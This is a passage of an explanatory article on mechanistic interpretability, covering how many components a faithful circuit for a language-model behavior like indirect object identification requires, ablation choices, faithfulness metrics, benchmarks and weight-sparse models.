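# How Many Components a Faithful Account of One Model Behavior Requires

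## What does it mean to count the components of a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies which parts of a neural network act on a given input, what each part does, and how the parts work together to compute the output. The field exists because nobody writes these computations by hand. Developers design a training process that sets the values of millions or billions of weights, and the finished network can complete a sentence or subtract two numbers by a method its developers do not know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

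Researchers often pick one narrow task that a language model does well, search for the parts that produce the right answer, and report how many they found. The number depends on what they count as a part, how they test whether the parts are enough, and how much of the behavior they want the parts to account for.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of this process that much later work builds on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear transformation, computes a result, and adds it back. At any depth, the stream is the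 sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study each head separately. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It computes many intermediate values, called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. GPT-2 small is a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that circuit researchers still use heavily. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP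 block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

Because outputs add, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge, a connection from one component's output to another's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The total is this large because every component can read from every earlier one, and because each head reads the stream three times. Two of these reads determine which tokens the head attends to, and the third supplies the information it copies.

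Heads and neurons are convenient units, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that both often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore count features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally stands for one concept. Researchers find features by training a separate network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. "Component" can mean a head, a neuron or a feature. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of one behavior.

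### Switching components off

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) covers the most studied example, indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model has to finish a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper scores the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The difference is a useful score because it cancels out the effect of any component that only makes all names more likely.

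Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the information that "John" occurs twice. The obvious test is an ablation, in which the researcher runs the model on the sentence, replaces that head's output with something uninformative, and measures how far the logit difference falls. But it is difficult to choose an uninformative replacement.

Replacing a head's output with zeros is simplest, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences kept the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as the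 fact that a name belongs in this position, but loses the identity of the names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have worked less well, because each one repeats a name and the average would still reflect that repetition.

A third option, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output from a run on another input. In the IOI case, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that this differs from mean ablation more than it seems to, because mean ablation inserts one averaged activation, which may match nothing the model ever produces, while resample ablation inserts real activations and averages their effects. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods delete only the information that varies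 across the chosen inputs. General grammar stays in place, so researchers can isolate a narrow task.

Resample ablation is one form of a broader technique, activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. For the IOI sentence it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the "Sally" sentence and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
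3. Record the change in the logit difference, and repeat for the next component.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original sentence into the "Sally" sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that this is a different experiment. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which components are necessary to keep the behavior, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If a later component responds only when two heads both supply a signal, corrupting either head breaks the behavior, but restoring just one does not bring it back. The first experiment therefore finds both heads and the second misses both. If either signal is enough, the results reverse.

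The choice of the second sentence matters just as much. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition, so patching finds components that deal with repetition. If a researcher instead replaces every name but keeps the pattern, patching finds components that carry the names and misses any that act the same way on both sentences.

Researchers can also patch a single edge, which changes a head's output for one later component and leaves it unchanged for the others. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) shows that patching a whole component is equivalent to patching every edge that leaves it.

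Testing 32,491 edges one by one takes a separate run of the model for each edge, and the burden grows with model size. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects. Hanna and colleagues describe an attribution score for each edge:

attribution score = (z′ − z) · g

Here z is the earlier component's output on the original sentence, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and g is the gradient of the loss at the later component's input. When the loss is the negative logit difference, g measures how fast the model's performance worsens as that input changes. The score multiplies this rate by the difference between z and z′. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the scores for every edge.

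The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it can be badly wrong. If the loss is flat around the original sentence, the score is near zero even when the full change would raise the loss substantially. Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two sentences (five in their experiments). Both versions only rank the edges. To find out whether the top-ranked edges are a good circuit, researchers still have to ablate all the others and run the model.

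### How much of the behavior survives

That final test yields the field's main measure, faithfulness. It is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

In a made-up example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on a set of IOI sentences, the model with every component ablated has 0.5, and a circuit of 20 heads has 3.2. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.2 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.90. If we didn't subtract the fully ablated score, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5 / 3.5, or 0.14, instead of 0.

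Faithfulness is defined as a share, but it can exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this happens when the components outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. In the example above, a circuit without them might reach a logit difference of 3.8, for a faithfulness of 1.1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones could therefore appear to recover the full behavior. One remedy is to compare the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the circuit's, as *MechRL* (2026) does, and to penalize a deviation in either direction.

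Faithfulness is also limited evidence of what the intact model relies on. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that a high value shows how much performance the circuit can support, but other components might take over if the circuit were gone. Researchers test for that separately, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, and call this property completeness.

The count also depends on which components the researchers considered ablating. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads, but they left every MLP block running. The model cannot do the IOI task without the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the 26 heads are only part of what the task needs. Similarly, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates MLP neurons only from layer 16 onward and leaves all attention heads and earlier neurons untouched.

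Researchers add components in order of rank until faithfulness reaches a target, and the number added is the size of the circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) records the number of edges at which faithfulness first reaches each of several targets, and treats anything below 85% as too partial to be a circuit. A count therefore means little without its target. It is also an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller set, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually do not claim to have found the smallest.

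### Two readings of the number

If a small set of components reproduces a behavior, and greater accuracy requires few additional components, it is natural to conclude that the model has a compact mechanism for the task. A person could check such a mechanism piece by piece. The IOI circuit is the standard example. By Wang and colleagues' measure, its 26 heads retain 87% of the model's performance, and the main groups of heads correspond to the steps of a short procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

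The procedure also implies that if the model depends on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit.

But each increase in accuracy might instead require many more components, with no point at which the list is finished. That would suggest the model uses a large collection of partial rules, each of which helps on some inputs, and a short description of the main ones would leave out much of what the model does. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic in roughly this way. They studied how models such as Llama3-8B complete prompts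 like "226 - 68 =". One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to an operand in a certain range or to some other pattern in the two numbers. None of these neurons computes 158 on its own, but each slightly raises the logit of that answer, and the effects add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

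Their result also shows why the count alone is not enough to determine which reading is right. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, but these neurons do not form one algorithm. A compact mechanism can also have a high count if its components are duplicated. Wang and colleagues found several copies of each type of head in the IOI circuit, and these copies increase the count without adding to the explanation. How the count changes as the faithfulness target rises is more informative than any single value, but redundancy could affect that too.

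The size of a circuit also does not measure how well anyone understands it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A list of components does not provide this ability until someone has worked out what the components do. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why some of the 26 IOI heads attend where they do.

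Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem in a much smaller network, with one layer of attention and no MLP blocks. They could rewrite it exactly as tables showing how each head changes the probability of each next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table for one head has around 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained, but that there was still far too much for a person to keep in mind. A few components can contain a huge amount of detail, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure an explanation's description length in bits. A short, readable explanation can also be wrong, and may be especially easy to believe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that without a test of faithfulness, an explanation can look plausible and still misdescribe the computation.

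## How many components does it take to reproduce a behavior?

Wang and colleagues found the 26-head IOI circuit by hand. They started at the model's output, looked for heads that affected it directly, and then traced which earlier heads those depended on. The circuit contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small and is 87% faithful. We can't infer from this one circuit how many heads 80% or 95% faithfulness would require. To find out, researchers use automated methods to produce circuits of many sizes for the same task.

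### From a ranking to a curve

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Give every edge in the model an attribution score for the task.
2. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores.
3. Keep the top k edges, ablate all the others, and run the model on a set of prompts.
4. Compute the faithfulness of what remains.
5. Repeat with a larger k, and plot faithfulness against k.

Because step 2 uses absolute values, the circuit includes edges that make the right answer less likely. Hanna and colleagues chose this deliberately, since ranking by signed scores would produce circuits that perform better but leave out edges that matter because they lower performance. The drawback is that the curve can fall when a harmful edge is added.

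The top k edges also may not connect to one another. If a circuit includes a head's output but none of its incoming edges, the head receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. For this task, the simplest attribution score produced circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and pruning removed every edge in them. The averaged-gradient version of the score avoided this problem because it gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is necessary for the task.

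The curve therefore depends on the search method as well as the model. *MechRL* compares several methods on GPT-2 small, using the measure of faithfulness based on the whole next-token distribution. Reaching 90% faithfulness on IOI took 1,000 edges when they were selected by attribution score. It took 211 with the ACDC algorithm, which ablates edges and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The model and the task were the same, so this fivefold difference comes from the search alone. Finding ACDC's smaller circuit took almost 12,000 runs of the model. On a simple logic puzzle, ACDC reached the target with 108 edges, while selection by attribution score failed to reach it with 3,000.

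Other methods may find even smaller circuits. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split each activation algebraically into the part that comes from a chosen source and the rest, without using gradients. On three tasks, including IOI, they report circuits with a faithfulness of 1 that contain fewer components than those from ACDC or attribution scores. They count attention heads, or heads at particular token positions, so their totals are not comparable with edge counts.

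### One behavior at five levels of faithfulness

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Elimadi measured this curve for two versions of GPT-2 small to test whether a model whose activations are easier to break into features also has smaller circuits. The test requires two models that differ in their activations but do the task equally well.

Elimadi further trained the released GPT-2 small on one billion tokens of web text in two ways. The standard model learned to predict the next token as usual. For the adversarially trained model, half of the training loss came from predictions made under attack. The attack shifted each token's vector by up to 10% of the average vector's length, in a direction chosen to make prediction worse. Both training runs used the same text in the same order.

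Afterward, the standard model got 99.6% of 1,000 IOI sentences right and the adversarially trained model got 99.4%. The adversarially trained model was much more robust to the attack, which raised its prediction loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

For each model, Elimadi scored all 32,491 edges on 200 IOI sentences, using the averaged-gradient method, and then measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes, from a single edge to the full graph. The table shows the smallest measured size that reached each target.

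| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

For the standard model, 3% of the edges are enough for 85% faithfulness, which fits the idea of a compact mechanism. Reaching 90% takes four times as many edges, and reaching 95% takes four times as many again, which is half of the graph. Someone who stopped at 85% would therefore describe the model's behavior very differently from someone who stopped at 95%.

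The table lists 1,000 edges for the adversarially trained model at four different targets because no measurements were taken between 512 and 1,000 edges. Faithfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.91 over that interval, passing all four targets. Each number in the table is therefore the upper end of a range that usually starts at about half that number.

The curve for this model also dips, with faithfulness of 0.97 at 2,000 edges, 0.92 at 4,000, and 0.98 at 8,000. Elimadi uses the first size at which the curve reaches a target, but the smallest measured size from which faithfulness stays above 95% is 8,000 edges. The standard model needs 16,000 edges by either criterion, so it needs eight times as many edges by the first and twice as many by the second.

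Adversarial training does seem to reduce the number of edges needed somewhat. Elimadi trained five more adversarial versions with weaker attacks or less weight on them, and three of these passed the study's robustness checks. All three needed fewer edges than the standard model, with at most 2,000 for either 90% or 95%. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, showed the same pattern. The standard model in that pair needed 8,000 edges for 95% instead of 16,000, so changing the training text alone moved the count by one step of the grid.

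The study covers one architecture and one kind of adversarial training, and IOI is the only task on which the models performed equally well. Elimadi tested a second task, in which the model has to complete a year so that a war ends after it began. The adversarially trained model again had the smaller circuit at 95%, but it was clearly worse at the task, so the smaller circuit might just reflect a weaker behavior. Elimadi ran the circuit search only once per model, on a fixed set of prompts, so we don't know how much the counts would vary with another 200 sentences.

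Elimadi also counted features, with a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream entering one of the later layers. In the standard model, 1,612 features were active at the relevant positions in the IOI prompts. Elimadi gave each feature an attribution score and added up the absolute scores from the largest down:

| Share of total attribution | Standard model (1,612 active) | Adversarially trained model (1,196 active) |
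|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 features | 43 features |
| 80% | 193 features | 163 features |
| 90% | 343 features | 276 features |

Here too, a small group of features accounts for most of the attribution. In the standard model, the top 343 features account for 90%, and the last 10% is spread over another 1,269. But attribution shares don't measure faithfulness, and Elimadi did not ablate those 1,269 features to test whether the top 343 could reproduce the behavior.

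The feature counts are 10% to 20% lower in the adversarially trained model at every level, but that model needs more edges at 70%, the same number at 85%, and far fewer at 95%. A model with simpler activations can therefore have a larger or a smaller circuit, depending on the target.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Whole curves are hard to compare across many methods, models and tasks, so researchers often summarize each curve with its area. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), introduced two such scores. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and grade-school science questions, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

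For each method, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of the edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and full performance, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including whatever makes its answers worse.

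On IOI, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama 3.1. Randomly ranked edges scored about 0.75, which is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model. The science questions were harder, and the best CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.11 on the easy set and 0.18 on the challenging one.

A method can have a CMD close to zero without finding tiny circuits, because the horizontal axis is linear and circuits with less than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of its length. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5%, its CMD would be about 0.03. That is close to the best scores for GPT-2 small, where 5% is around 1,600 edges. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes weighting small circuits more heavily for this reason.

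CPR has a different problem, which is that a circuit can score high and still account poorly for the model's actual behavior. In a later competition on the benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for the averaged-gradient method on IOI in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. These circuits favored the right name far more strongly than the model does.

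Three teams submitted eight methods to the competition's circuit track. One team averaged the edge scores from four existing methods and achieved the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where simple attribution scores had achieved 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on whether they used CPR or CMD. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to evaluate another attribution method on Llama 3.1.

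*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components. A strongly harmful edge has a high absolute score, so it enters the circuit early and lowers faithfulness. This likely happened in Elimadi's measurements, where the standard model's 32-edge circuit had a faithfulness of −1.08, well below that of the fully ablated model. The objection is sound for small circuits, but small circuits have little weight in CMD. In larger circuits, leaving out harmful edges can push faithfulness above 1, which CMD also counts as an error.

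Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest. On this test, 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method scored 0.81. Testing each edge by patching it scored 0.28, although this method had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the score may be low because the method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. A good area score on one model therefore does not guarantee that a method will find the right edges in another.

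The area can also mislead about which model has the smaller circuit. Elimadi computes it on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the circuit has the same width and the maximum area is about 10.4. The standard model has an area of 0.87, against 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. By this measure the standard model's behavior is easier to recover, even though it takes eight times as many edges to reach 95% faithfulness. Its larger area comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, none of which reaches 75% faithfulness. Elimadi therefore uses the area to describe partial recovery, not to measure circuit size.

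On a linear axis like the benchmark's, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, so the order reverses. Elimadi also tried a rule for selecting edges that keeps the circuit connected, which raised the logarithmic area on IOI by 0.81, three times the original gap between the two models.

### Choosing a target

Most of the targets in published work are conventions. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. *MechRL* compares methods at 90%. When training its own search method, it sets a separate target for each behavior, just below the best that a pool of 3,000 candidate edges can achieve, because a shared target would be out of reach for some behaviors and trivial for others. Separate targets make the search practical, but they reflect what the method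 can do rather than how much of the behavior needs explaining.

A circuit should at least be more faithful than random circuits, but this is a low standard. Hsu and colleagues check that their circuits are more faithful than random ones containing up to 60% of the model. In the benchmark, random circuits recover so little that almost any deliberate choice of edges would beat them. The comparison can show that a circuit's faithfulness isn't due to chance, but it can't help in choosing between faithfulness thresholds of 85% and 95%.

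Another option is to stop where the curve flattens, which for Elimadi's standard model would be at about 1,000 edges. Going from 512 edges to 1,000 adds 14 percentage points of faithfulness, while the next 7,000 edges add only 4. But the 8,000 after that add another 7, so a researcher who stopped at 1,000 would miss whatever those later edges do.

The meaning of a faithfulness score also depends on what 0% stands for. In Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, the corrupted sentences make the two names about equally likely, so a circuit with 85% faithfulness keeps roughly 85% of the logit difference. Elimadi's corrupted sentences swap the two names, which should reverse the logit difference while keeping it about the same size. A faithfulness of 0% then means a reversed difference, 50% means no difference, and 85% means only about 70% of the original difference. On this scale, a circuit needs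 a faithfulness of about 95% to keep 90% of the difference.

Even with a fixed zero point, an average doesn't show how the missing performance is spread across sentences. A circuit with 85% faithfulness might be slightly less confident than the full model on every sentence, or it might match the model on most sentences and fail completely on the rest. Slightly lower confidence hardly matters to someone who wants to know why the model usually picks "Mary", but complete failure on some sentences means the explanation is missing a case. Researchers could distinguish the two by reporting how often the circuit and the model agree on individual sentences.

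The best justification for a faithfulness target is the circuit's intended use. A target of 85% may be enough for learning the main steps of a procedure. Claiming that nothing else in the model affects the answer requires much higher faithfulness, and even 95% would be weak support if the remaining 5% were concentrated in a few unusual inputs. Because readers will use the circuit differently, a study is most useful if it reports faithfulness at every circuit size it measured, as Elimadi does, instead of a single component count.

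## Can the test make a circuit look smaller than it is?

A faithfulness target doesn't specify how researchers should ablate everything outside the circuit. If the replacement activations still contain useful information, or if the rest of the network makes up for what is missing, a small circuit can reach the target with help from components that aren't counted.

### The same circuit under different tests

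*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, examines how much these choices matter for circuits that other researchers had published. A test involves six decisions, such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which values to insert, and whether to treat each token position separately. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six.

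Miller and colleagues then retested the 26-head IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness when they replaced heads' activations with averages (mean ablation), keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. But their hypothesis was about specific edges, and ablating heads leaves every edge among the 26 in place. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%. Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

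Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 0.89. Computing a ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives 1.38. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

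The scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average of 87% partly reflects very high and very low scores offsetting each other. Scores for circuits built from features can be just as erratic. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a 70-million-parameter model and 0.07 for a circuit in a version of Gemma. Adding features brought faithfulness closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly.

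The circuit needed to reach a given score also depends on the test. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a network's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the network carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model because researchers had graded circuits found with resample ablation against an answer that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

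They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, whereas a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the components that supply it. Neither test is wrong, but a circuit has less to explain under mean ablation, so a smaller count isn't evidence of a simpler mechanism.

### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret if we know how other circuits score on the same test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared six published circuits with random ones. Two were compiled with Tracr, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. They built each random circuit by adding the edges of random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They drew 100 random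 circuits of each size and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them.

The IOI circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. So did the circuit for the greater-than task, the same kind of year completion that Elimadi used. This margin is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing one important edge, however many others it has. Shi and colleagues found that a random circuit's chance of matching the published circuit roughly followed its chance of containing all of that circuit's edges.

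The comparison is good evidence that these circuits contain important edges, but it can't detect unnecessary ones, because a circuit with twice as many edges as it needs would pass just as easily. Shi and colleagues therefore tested each edge separately. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. Since the added path should be useless, this shows how much change to expect from removing an irrelevant edge. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no larger effect, that edge is probably unnecessary.

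By this test, the IOI and greater-than circuits both had unnecessary edges. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or 50% in the greater-than circuit, hardly changed faithfulness. So a stricter test won't always increase a published count.

Shi and colleagues found another problem when they ablated the circuits and kept the rest of the model. When they replaced activations with ones from corrupted sentences, ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This can happen because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the corrupted sentence, while replacing only some of them mixes activations from two sentences in a way the model never would by itself. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Severe damage from removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence on its own that the circuit is a good one.

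### Transformers trained to have small circuits

None of these circuits come from models trained to be easy to take apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, makes a much stronger claim of compactness about models trained for that purpose. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

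The models learned to predict the next token of synthetic Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training, because starting sparse gave worse results. They also restricted activations, usually allowing only a quarter to be nonzero at each location.

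They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string to continue with ".add" or "+=".

To find a circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learned an on/off switch for every node:

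1. Define a node as a single neuron, attention channel, or connection point to one channel of the residual stream.
2. Give each node a switch, and replace the activation of any node that is switched off with its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on, without changing the model's weights.
4. Choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

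Each edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight between two nodes, while each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges stands for many weights, so the counts aren't comparable. For a fair comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a dense model in the same way, choosing a dense and a sparse model with the same loss on the training data. Across the range of task losses they tried, the sparse model's circuits had on average roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

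The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP block activates on any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but only 9 are needed for this task.

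Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuits and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least when ablation meant replacing each activation with its average.

Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed width also improved predictions but made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones.

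They chose mean ablation partly because they thought patching between paired prompts was too easy. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name in place and a circuit can pass without the part that carries it from one line to another. They don't regard mean ablation as a complete test either. They would prefer causal scrubbing, which, among other things, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on a randomly chosen input. Their circuits did not fully pass it.

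A more basic problem is that the target in step 4 measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely it imitates the model. Pruning can therefore find any combination of nodes that gives the right answer, even if the full model gets the answer another way.

### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tests whether this happens. Drori trained dense and sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, a simplified form of IOI that also uses pronouns, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a period or a question mark.

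The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits also looked easy to interpret.

Drori then changed the first task to a nonsense one, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Nothing in the training data would teach a model this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

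The difference between 10 and 30 is somewhat reassuring, since the behavior the model had learned was easier to find. But 30 nodes is still a very small circuit, and it can't be the cause of a behavior that the full model doesn't have. Setting the switches allowed enough freedom to build a new behavior from existing parts. Drori notes that earlier researchers had similarly gotten good performance from vision networks with random weights just by choosing which parts to use.

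Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In one pronoun circuit, the relevant attention head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only channels that were nearly inactive on all tokens except names, so the head didn't need to attend to the name in particular. A reader of this circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

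Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned model than in the full model. In an IOI circuit, one node indicated the gender of the first name and raised or lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation on the final token did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model. Ablating everything else had changed these nodes' inputs, which changed what the nodes represented.

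The clearest failure was in generalization. In the simplified IOI task, the model sees a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue with "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people had different genders. On those sentences, the model can get the right answer by either of two rules, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or choosing the one that doesn't match the second. The rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it clearly wasn't relying on the second rule alone.

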